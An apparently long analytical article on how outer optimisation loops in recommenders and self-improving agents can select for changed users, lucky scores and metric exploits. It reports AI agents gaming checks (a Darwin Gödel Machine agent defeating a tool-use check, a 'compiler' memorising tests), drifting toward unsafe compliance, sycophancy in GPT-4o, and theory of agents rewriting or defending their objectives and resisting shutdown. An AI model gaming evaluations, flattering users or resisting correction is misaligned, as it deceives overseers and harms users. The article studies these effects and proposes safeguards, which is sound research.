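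The accounts people follow supply much of what the ranker can choose from later. A ranker that changes which accounts people follow changes its own inputs, so this is literally auto-induced distributional shift, observed in real users. It isn't evidence that the ranker learned to cause the shift because doing so was rewarded, since X's algorithm might favour those accounts for many other reasons.

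The result also helps to explain why earlier experiments found no effect on users' attitudes. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. This changed the political content they saw and reduced their use of the apps, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. If a ranker's influence on users persists after the ranker is switched off, switching it off is unlikely to reveal that influence.

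Other researchers have reordered feeds without the platform's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) used a browser extension to rearrange political posts on X. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) reports that moving hostile posts down for ten days in that experiment narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues' own experiment was larger, giving 9,386 people either the usual feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. The alternatives favoured material such as constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, and news from reliable sources. On average they narrowed the gap by about 1.5 points, but they had no detectable effect on well-being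 or knowledge of the news, and people reported somewhat worse experiences on social media.

Averaged over all five, the alternative feeds reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. If the same pattern held for any one feed, an outer loop that selected for active time would keep that feed on X and discard it on Facebook and Reddit, regardless of its effect on polarisation.

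Audits of YouTube and Google Search are more reassuring. Gauthier and colleagues cite several that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see ever more of the same views. According to Milli and colleagues, studies of YouTube found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests they were looking for such material. The results from X complicate that reading, because a subscription can result from an earlier recommendation. An audit also covers only the ranker in use at the time, so it can't show what a new outer loop would select.

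Feedback can also build up without an outer loop. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* proposes that Democrats on X often reply to posts they object to, and that the ranker treats the replies as interest and shows them more such posts. The researchers haven't yet tested this explanation with an experiment. If it is right, the ranker would reinforce a habit of arguing even though each training step only trains it to predict the next reply.

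### Loops that select for retention or app time

An outer loop can learn to change users only if a candidate ranker has a lasting effect on them and that effect improves the metric the loop selects for. The loop must also measure late enough to capture the improvement, and the improvement must be large enough to affect which ranker it selects.

The experiment on X is evidence that the first of these can happen. None of the field experiments tested the second, which would require checking whether the changed users later became easier to predict or more engaged under a new ranker. The last two depend on the loop. Meta's search agent chose candidates by their predictions on stored data, which a candidate can't influence, so the agent couldn't gain from changing people during its month of work. YouTube's agents also use live metrics, and Kuaishou's select for time spent in the app. Their live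 tests run for days or weeks, which gives each candidate time to affect the people whose behaviour determines whether it is selected.

These loops are weaker than population-based training in some respects. They compare designs rather than copying weights every few steps, and people review the results before a full release. Their gains are also often so small that noise could hide a benefit from changed users. They are stronger in other respects. A company that runs a hundred experiments a week has something like the large populations that failed Krueger and colleagues' tests most often. An agent that can write rewards could also add a term for return visits, which would reward the inner loop for effects that appear later.

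An outer loop can also favor rankers that drive users away if its metric averages only active users. In a hypothetical app, 80 people spend 30 minutes a day and 20 people spend 10, for an average of 26. If a new ranker drives the 20 away, the average among active users rises to 30, and a loop that selects for that average will favor the new ranker. The average falls to 24 if it includes everyone who was in the test at the start. Counting everyone removes the reward for driving users away, but a ranker could still gain by making the remaining people use the app more compulsively.

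The claim that the loops at YouTube or Kuaishou already select for changed users is therefore an inference. Simulations have demonstrated the mechanism, and the experiment on X found that a ranker can have lasting effects on real people, but no published study connects the two findings. In describing their systems, the companies don't report testing for such selection.

### A test that could detect it

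A company could look for the effect by randomly assigning people to one of two rankers for several months. One would be the ranker that the outer loop selected for its live results, and the other would be a ranker of similar accuracy that the company chose using stored data alone. Both groups would then get the same recommendations for a few weeks. A clear difference between the groups in those weeks would be a lasting effect of the earlier rankers.

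The final recommendations can't draw on each person's recent history or the accounts they now follow, because then the two groups would see different things. Random items would solve this, and YouTube already occasionally moves a random candidate to the top of the list. The company could train the same simple model on each group's reactions to the random items and compare the errors. If people who had used the loop's ranker were consistently easier to predict, or if more of the hard-to-predict people in that group had left, the loop would have been selecting for changed users. The comparison ranker is essential because every ranker changes people to some extent.

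The test would need about 17,000 people in each group, which is not many for these companies, to detect a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. That difference is roughly the size of the effect on polarisation that Stray and colleagues found. The group size comes from the formula Chou gives for A/B tests, with a two-sided 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

A positive result would not prove harm, because people can also become more predictable by discovering what they enjoy. The company would also need to ask users what they want. Milli and colleagues, for example, asked Twitter users whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones in their feed.

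## When the score improves and the system does not

An outer loop's score can rise steadily while the system gets no better. The loop may keep a change that scored well by luck, in which case a second measurement would probably show no gain. It may also keep a change that scores well every time for a reason unrelated to the goal, and repeating the same measurement would not reveal the problem. Both problems grow with the size of the search, and agents have made large searches easy to run.

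### The best of seven worthless changes

If an agent writes seven changes to a ranker and none has any effect, their scores will still differ because training includes random steps. If this noise follows a normal distribution, the best of the seven will score, on average, 1.35 standard deviations better than the mean. The best of a hundred will score 2.5 standard deviations better, and the best of a thousand 3.2. A loop that always kept the top scorer would report a gain in every round, and trying more candidates would make the reported gain larger.

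*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) calls this effect the winner's curse. It also inflates the winning score when a search finds good changes, since the winner is usually both good and lucky. A retest corrects for the luck if only the new score counts, because that score played no part in choosing the winner.

Meta's search agent tested about seven candidates a round but did not simply keep the best. Each candidate had to beat a repeat run from the same round by 0.0005, which Li and colleagues set at the average difference between such runs in the past. They don't estimate how many worthless changes would pass, but their threshold allows a rough calculation. It assumes that they averaged the size of the differences, ignoring the sign, and that the noise is normal. If s is the standard deviation of the difference between two runs of the same model, the average size of that difference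 is

s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 × s

A candidate with no real effect passes if it happens to beat the repeat run by more than this margin, which it would do about 21% of the time. Meta's agent accepted 29.6% of its 1,097 candidates. If every candidate had either no effect or was certain to pass because it was a real improvement, these rates would imply that about 117 of the accepted candidates were real improvements and 208 passed by chance. The true number that passed by chance is probably lower, because many changes make a ranker worse, and a harmful change passes less often than one with no effect.

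Lucky passes also come in batches, because every candidate in a round is compared with the same repeat run. If that run scores one standard deviation worse than usual, each worthless candidate has a 45% chance of passing, and about three of the seven will.

But training noise can't explain the campaign's whole gain. On the same assumptions, the luckiest of about 1,100 identical rankers would score only 0.0014 above average, while the campaign improved the score by 0.022. The A/B test then found a gain among live users. The lucky changes probably made the ranker more complicated without adding much to the total gain.

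The repeat runs also can't reveal adaptive overfitting, in which a search gradually fits the peculiarities of the examples used to score it. Li and colleagues scored every candidate, including those in the repeat runs, on the same stored examples, 131,072 for clicks and 55,234 for downstream engagement. A search can overfit such a set over the course of a thousand trials. They acknowledge in the paper's checklist that the paper does not discuss this risk. The A/B test is better evidence because it recorded new behaviour.

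Kuaishou's agents took 100 changes to A/B testing, and ten qualified for release. Suppose that none of the 100 had any effect, and that Kuaishou counted a gain as real at the one-sided 2.5% level. Chance would then produce 2.5 successes on average, and ten or more in fewer than one campaign in a thousand. Most of the ten gains were therefore probably real, although two or so may not have been. *AgentX* also describes filters that this calculation ignores, including human review of ideas, production checks and guardrails that can block a change whose gain is due to chance. But the evaluation agent can recommend extending a test, which makes a false positive more likely unless the threshold allows for it.

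### Goodhart's law

Better statistics don't help when a change exploits the measure itself. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes this problem. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) quotes Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording of the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The law can apply even to a measure that was good to begin with. In a hypothetical app, rankers that led people to save more posts may also have satisfied them more, which would make saves a reasonable proxy for satisfaction. An agent that tries hundreds of changes to increase saves may then find one that past rankers never used, such as favouring posts that people save because they are too long to read. Every repeat of the test will show more saves, even though saves no longer indicate satisfaction. This can happen without any intention to deceive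 if the agent makes enough attempts.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a version of this in programming. Agents were given 30 tasks, ranging from a small data-format reader to an operating-system kernel, each with a written specification and visible tests. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as the specification required. For a database, for example, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might need both in one query.

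The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many failed the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates grew by about 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search did not reliably close the gap. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That is too broad, because combining features is harder than building them separately, so an agent that tried honestly could also fail the hidden tests. Either way, anyone relying on the visible score would think the program was finished when it wasn't.

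### From proof to testing

One way to rule out false improvements would be to demand proof. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as the first concept of a fully self-referential solver. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, state its condition, which amounts to

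expected utility with the rewrite > expected utility without it

Utility is the quantity the designers want the program to maximise. The program must prove this inequality before it makes the change, and a good test result is not enough.

Requiring a proof keeps the machine from adopting a rewrite just because it scored well by chance. It doesn't remove Goodhart's problem, because the proof concerns utility as the designers defined it. If they defined it as watch time, the machine could adopt a rewrite that provably increases watch time but leaves viewers worse off.

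Such proofs are almost never available in practice. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool might help or confuse the agent, depending on how the agent's language model was trained, and nobody can prove which in advance. A proof about a recommender would also need to cover how millions of people will react to its recommendations.

Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine therefore replaces proof with benchmark tests. It starts with one coding agent, which runs on a fixed language model and has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive.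 The archive keeps weaker agents too, because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. When the original agent made all the changes, progress tapered off early, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving themselves. The rules for choosing agents from the archive stayed fixed.

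The results on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, show how much the score used in a search can overstate an improvement. On the 50 exercises that the system used to compare agents, the score rose 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark it rose 16.5 points, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The full benchmark includes those 50 exercises, so the gain on the other exercises alone was probably smaller still.

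Most of the improvement was real, however. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as high as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. When the researchers replaced the SWE-bench agent's language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent.

These tests rest on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by the agents descended from it.

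### A perfect score without a solution

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in its language model, which sometimes wrote as if it had used a tool when it had not. Software searched the records for signs of the fault and scored each agent out of 2.

One agent partly corrected the fault and scored 1.67. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it had defeated the check and left the fault in place, even though it was told not to alter what the check relied on. A loop that used only the score would have selected the second agent.

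The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification. They report that such cases were more frequent when the agents could see it, so hiding the code helped but did not solve the problem. They found the false solution because they had a record of every change and looked at the code.

### Agents that drift

A score can also rise for legitimate reasons while something it doesn't measure gets worse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls harmful drift in agents that learn from their own work "misevolution". The paper tests agents that retrain their language model, store memories, build tools or rearrange their workflows.

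In one experiment, a coding agent built on the language model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

In another case, an optimiser spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow on programming exercises. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the new workflow looked harmless. It generated three answers and combined them, and the combining step sometimes chose a more detailed answer that was also more dangerous.

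A simulated customer-service agent is a closer parallel to a recommender that learns from ratings. Its behaviour remained stable for about 50 rounds, so a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with high ratings. Its safety had collapsed by round 60.

Simple remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, well short of the original 99.4%. Adding a warning to the optimised workflow raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. In a test of building and reusing tools, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Shao and colleagues suggest automatic security checks but did not try them.

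These experiments used language models from 2025 or earlier, and each of the two large drops in refusals comes from a single model, so the percentages may not apply to newer agents. But refusals dropped even though neither agent had trained on harmful examples. The same kind of drift could occur at Kuaishou, which uses a replay test to decide which edits to its agents' instructions to accept. An agent could score higher on the listed criteria while becoming less careful about something the criteria omit.

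### How much of the gain survives

Several groups checked claims of self-improvement more strictly in 2026. They studied harness evolution, in which software repeatedly rewrites the harness around a fixed language model, much as Kuaishou's system does.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared harness evolution with trying each task five times, using 89 command-line tasks and three language models. When the methods could use each task's tests, the evolved harnesses raised the average success rate from 67.6% to 69.7%. Making five separate attempts and using the tests to select a correct one raised it to 82.0%.

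This comparison is somewhat unfair to the evolved harness, because a harness costs money once and then works on every later task, while repeated attempts cost extra each time and need a test to identify the right answer. A more damaging result is that the evolved harnesses gained an average of 0.0 points on 34 tasks that the search had not used. But in long games with detailed feedback, revising the harness for each game beat repeated attempts on the same budget, by 80% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and by 11% on another.

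Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to find out where such gains come from. They divide each gain into

measured gain = overfitting + extra computing + remainder

The researchers estimated overfitting by disabling the shortcuts they could find in the evolved harness and measuring how far its score fell. They estimated the effect of extra computing by letting the original harness use as much computing as the evolved one. The gain left after subtracting both effects is an upper limit on general improvement, because some of it may come from shortcuts they missed.

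They examined 25 combinations of language model, benchmark and search method, and found a statistically significant gain in 21. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. Averaging their results by benchmark shows how much these figures depend on the type of task:

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computing | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
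| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench (software problems) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The household and mathematics benchmarks contain regularities that a program can exploit, such as a recurring position for the correct answer. In one case, the harness grew to 503 lines of fixed rules and solved every household task in the search set without calling the language model. SWE-bench seems to offer fewer such shortcuts, but two harnesses whose whole gain there fell into the remainder did worse than the original on new tasks. The search had picked each of them as the best of several, so luck may explain part of their apparent gain.

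The 54% does not apply to YouTube or Meta, whose agents work on different problems and whose final results come from live users. But an offline ranking score can still contain regularities of its own, and Meta's gains from reduced label smoothing may reflect such regularities.

### Fresh data

The most direct safeguard is to test the result on data that the search has never used. Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI did this in AIDE², a system in which an agent rewrites the code of a research agent. The research agent sees one set of scores while it works, and the system selects the best version using private scores from other data. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the private score from 0.703 to 0.778.

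The private score had by then been used to choose among many versions, so it was no longer an independent test. The researchers therefore ran the final version on four outside benchmarks. It beat the first version on all of them and matched or beat an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. One benchmark concerned weather forecasting, which the system had never worked on. These are the company's own results, but they are much stronger evidence than the private score alone.

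Holding back part of the same benchmark gives weaker protection. When Ding and colleagues added validation scores to one of their search methods, it still overfitted. *Bad Genius* (2026) notes that a shortcut may work on every task in a benchmark, including those held back, so the researchers also vary how the benchmark presents its tasks. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) mixes five benchmarks during the search, so that a change has to work on all of them, and then tests on five others.

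Every A/B test of a recommender collects new data on user behaviour. This protects against overfitting to old logs, but not against a bad metric. If a clickbait headline raises clicks among this week's users, it will probably do the same next week. Detecting a bad metric requires a different measurement, such as asking people whether the item was worth their time.

### Repeated runs

Repeating a test makes a change less likely to pass by luck. If Meta's agent had retested every accepted candidate against a new repeat run, a worthless change would have had to pass twice, and its chance of acceptance would have fallen from 21% to about 4.5%. The agent would have needed about 30% more candidate runs, plus the new repeat runs. It would also have rejected more good changes. For example, a change whose true gain is exactly 0.0005 passes one test half the time and two tests only a quarter of the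 time.

Srikanth and colleagues averaged each task over several runs before comparing versions, but they warn that one false acceptance can derail the rest of the search. NetEase's KEEP ratchet has the same weakness. AIDE² wrote its own rule to guard against lucky scores, which penalised candidates far from the median of the leading group. But when the researchers replayed the rule on their test runs, they found it had never changed which candidate the agent chose.

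The most important experiments can also take too many resources to repeat often enough. To find out whether the improved agent was better at improving agents, Srikanth and colleagues put a version from midway through the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent. Each led three runs of 50 steps, and the average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. AIDE² had clearly produced better research agents, but the results varied too much between runs to show whether it had produced a better improver.

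*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a good study must show that an agent's later success came from the change it kept, not from repeated exposure to the evaluator. Running the old and new versions of the agent on the same unseen tasks, with equal budgets, would separate the two explanations.

### Evaluators that the agent cannot edit

An agent that can change the test can raise its score without doing the task, so the scoring code should run where the agent has no write permission. Changes to the reward itself raise further problems, but the basic precaution is that the agent shouldn't score its own work. Kuaishou applies part of this precaution by having ordinary code, rather than a language model, read the results from the training logs.

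The evidence for keeping scores private is encouraging but incomplete. Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE²'s agents on writing faster code for graphics processors, a task they had not used in the search. They counted how often code ran faster in isolation but lost the gain inside a real training program. This happened in 55% of cases for the first agent (about 21 of 38) and 32% for the last (about 12). The rate for the engineers' agent was 39% (about 15), so its difference from the last agent could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't test a version in which the research agent could see the private scores, so they can't tell whether privacy caused the drop.

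AIDE² also showed that keeping scores private isn't enough, because an agent could affect how its evaluator ran without seeing them. One scoring program crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed. The system added a patch to its research agent that prevented the crash, and the researchers note that it repaired the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. The repair was useful, but a safer design would let the agent report such a fault and leave the repair to an engineer, who could then rescore both the old and new versions with the corrected program.

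## What happens when a system can edit its own objective

Wang and colleagues don't let YouTube's agents judge a new reward by training loss, because an easier prediction task gives a lower loss. A system that chose its reward by training loss would pick whichever reward was easiest to predict, regardless of how well that reward served users.

### The easiest reward to learn

Even a change of units can distort a comparison of losses. Suppose the reward is minutes watched and the ranker's predictions are always off by four minutes, so the squared error is 16. Expressing the same reward in hours divides the squared error by 60², or 3,600, to about 0.004, but the ranker still puts videos in the same order.

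Dividing the loss by that of a simple baseline, as Meta's normalised entropy does, can correct for differences in units but not for targets that are easy to predict. A reward that counted only clicks people were bound to make, like the visits to a friend's profile that misled Meta's first search agent, would still score well. In the extreme case, a reward of 1 for every video gives a loss of zero, and the ranker learns nothing about which video to show.

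The solution is to judge every reward by a measure that the reward can't change. If r is the reward and θ*(r) the ranker trained on it, the two ways of choosing are

by its own loss: choose r to minimise L(θ*(r); r)

by an outside measure: choose r to maximise M(θ*(r))

r affects the training in both lines, but it affects the score only in the first. YouTube's offline version of M can be the "long-watch correlation", which measures how well a trained ranker's predictions match long watches. A reward of 1 for everything fails this test because it trains the ranker to give every video the same score, which can't distinguish long watches from short ones.

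An outside measure blocks trivial rewards, but it also strongly influences which reward wins. If the measure is long-watch correlation, a reward that simply counts long watches should score very well, so the engineer who picks the measure comes close to picking the reward. YouTube's live tests are a further check because they use the company's north star metrics.

In one case the agents relied on live tests alone. Engineers had tried for several months, without success, to adjust the settings of an existing reward so that it improved results both on the watch page and across YouTube. The online agent found suitable values for four settings in two weeks. The gain was 0.05% across YouTube (95% confidence interval, 0.01% to 0.08%) and 0.21% on the watch page (0.13% to 0.29%). The comparison was fair because changing the reward did not change how the live metrics were defined. But effects that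 take longer than two weeks to appear could not have guided the search.

### Three kinds of agent

People at YouTube keep the outside measure fixed. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what an agent that could replace its own objective would do if nobody kept such a measure fixed.

In their model, the agent takes an ordinary action at each step and may also replace its utility function, the formula that scores each situation from 0 to 1. The agent tries to maximise the total of its scores, with later scores counting for less. Each step into the future multiplies a score by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The value of an action is therefore

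value = expected (score now + γ × value of everything afterwards)

Two details of this formula determine what the agent does: which utility function provides the scores, and whose behaviour the agent predicts after the change. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by their answers:

- A **hedonistic** agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future with its present function, and predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it changes.
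- A **realistic** agent also uses its present function, but predicts how the modified version of itself would act.

Their example is a chess program that earns points for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug, it can type a command that sets its utility to 1 for ever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 0.9 and that normal play scores 0.6 per step, for a total of 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. After the command, the program would have no reason to play well, and its moves would score only 0.1 by the original function. If typing the command costs nothing on the current step, the three agents value their options as follows:

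| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Plays on |

The hedonistic agent expects a score of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. No plan can beat that, because 1 is the highest possible score, so rewriting the objective is always an optimal choice for this agent. A loop that picked its reward by training loss would go wrong in much the same way, since the new objective would be used to measure its own success. In the worst case, Everitt and colleagues warn, the altered agent would act only to survive and keep receiving its score, and might be hard to stop. In milder cases it would have no incentive to resist being shut down.

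The ignorant agent is indifferent between rewriting its objective and leaving it alone because it predicts that it will play the same moves either way. It has no incentive to make the change but may do so by accident, or damage itself in some other way.

The realistic agent scores 0.6 on the current step and expects its successor to earn 0.1 on each later one, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5. It refuses the command without needing a rule against self-modification, and it can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out acting optimally, every version it turns itself into will also act optimally by the original objective. At each step, installing a version that would act worse in even one situation that might arise has a lower value than keeping a good one, so an optimal agent never installs it.

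### What the proof assumes

The proof applies to an idealised agent that always finds the best action and knows exactly how each change to itself would affect it. The model lets the agent make any modification at any time, which overstates what real systems can do. It also assumes that modifications don't directly affect the agent's beliefs or the scores it gives to situations, and that nobody else can change the agent. As a next step, Everitt and colleagues mention studying an agent that has to learn what its modifications do.

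The theorem doesn't cover tampering with the evidence, either. A realistic chess agent would keep its goal of winning but might still alter the chessboard program to report wins that had not happened. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the agent that defeated a check on false tool use did something closer to such tampering than to changing its goal.

Not every kind of learning counts as self-modification. Q-learning changes which action a program takes in a given situation, but Everitt and colleagues treat the whole learning procedure as one unchanging policy. By the same reasoning, a ranker that retrains every day on a fixed reward isn't rewriting its objective.

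Keeping the original objective also helps only if that objective is good. If the designers made a mistake in it and wanted to correct it, the realistic agent would resist. If they had meant the objective to change as the agent learned more about what people value, the agent would have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning.

### Would a system protect its objective?

Before this proof, Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their utility functions from change unless their designers counteract the tendency. For example, an agent whose goal is to win at chess will win more often if it keeps that goal.

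Omohundro allows for exceptions. For instance, an agent that others might blackmail could benefit from visibly changing its goals so that it would never pay. Everitt and colleagues narrow the argument further, because only their realistic agent reliably behaves as Omohundro predicts. To behave that way, an agent needs more than intelligence: it must also foresee the effects of a change and judge them by its present goal.

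Today's ranking loops show no sign of this aim. Ordinary training fits YouTube's ranker to a reward, and the ranker never compares a future under that reward with a future under another. The agents that write rewards are assigned to replace the old reward, so they have no obvious reason to defend it. Engineers choose the north star metrics, and if they changed them, the agents would receive a different prompt.

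This is a good reply to anyone who thinks these loops already guard their objectives, but it is a weak reply to Omohundro, whose argument is about more advanced systems. It also relies on published descriptions, and none of the companies reports testing how its agents respond when engineers change the metrics.

The realistic agent resists changes to its objective. Leaving the outer objective to people avoids this problem only if they are willing to revise it. Facebook and OpenAI each revised an objective, and both cases show how hard it can be to notice that a revision has gone wrong.

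### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, explained that the ranker would predict which posts people might want to discuss with friends and show those higher up. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article that draws on internal documents, give the points the company used to measure success:

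| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare, or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Without the multipliers, a holiday photo with 100 likes would earn 100 points. A political post with 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and 5 long comments from people arguing would earn 10 + 50 + 150 = 210 points. A significant comment earned the same points whether it was insulting or kind.

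To help set the values, Facebook surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to a CNN Business report that KVIA carried. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. But a survey about ordinary comments can't show what sort of comments people will write once the feed favours posts that attract them.

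Facebook's leaders said the change was for users' well-being. Internal documents also show a commercial reason, since likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017. Tests in August 2018 found that people spent less time on Facebook, as the company had predicted. But the new objective looked successful on the metrics Facebook wanted to raise, since the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved.

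In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Facebook's researchers also found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it brought comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained that the feed rewarded divisive material, though he had an interest in the matter because his company depended on Facebook for traffic.

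This response would have been hard to detect with an ordinary A/B test. Such a test randomly assigns viewers to the old or new ranker, but publishers write the same posts for both groups. While only a few viewers have the new ranker, publishers have little reason to change what they write. Once most viewers have it, a comparison group kept on the old ranker still sees posts written for the new one, so the test can understate the harm.

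Outside evidence suggests the same thing but can't establish the cause. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change* (2019) reports data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that articles on divisive topics did better after the change. But the news itself also changed that year, and Facebook's spokesman pointed out that political divisions had been growing for decades. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that such effects arise from people and algorithms influencing each other, and that researchers are far from able to observe the whole process.

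### How Facebook revised the objective

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts that reach people through long chains of reshares. His colleagues later identified a more specific cause of this spread, a term in the ranking formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's position if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, weakening this term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

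The integrity team wanted to extend the change to other subjects. According to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing this but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In effect, he was using the existing objective to judge a correction to it, as the realistic agent does. Such a correction will often fail this test because it holds back posts that score well on the metric. Facebook had not applied the same rule in 2018, when it accepted a fall in time spent to pursue the new goal.

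Other revisions changed the points themselves. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists internal notes on reducing the effect of angry reactions and on removing bullying, engagement bait and excessive comments from the metric. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares for political content. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) also describes later changes in which Facebook showed people less civic content and stopped recommending political groups.

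### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI's mistake also began with a change to the reward, though in a chatbot rather than a recommender. The company trains the models behind ChatGPT on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, one of these models, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

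OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is the main reward plus w times the user's rating. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on the rating, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With w = 0, training favours the honest answer. Once w passes 0.5, it favours the flattering one, and at w = 1 the totals are 1.3 and 1.5. The honest answer still scores higher on the main reward, but the difference in ratings outweighs that. OpenAI did not publish its reward weights, and it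 called its explanation an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings were to blame.

The update did well in offline evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy before release. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive measurements, and it decided to launch the update.

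| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed its instructions |
| Monday 28 | Began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day |

The A/B tests were a poor check on this change. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If a model is trained to earn good ratings, good ratings in a live test show that the training worked, but the answers could still be bad for people. Facebook's new metric had a similar weakness, because a feed designed to produce comments could be expected to produce more of them.

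The tests were probably also too short. OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy being told that a bad plan is brilliant and regret that praise only after carrying out the plan.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. The test should help with sycophancy, but another bad reward may produce a fault that nobody has thought to test for. The testers' impressions were useful in this case because they didn't depend on the ratings.

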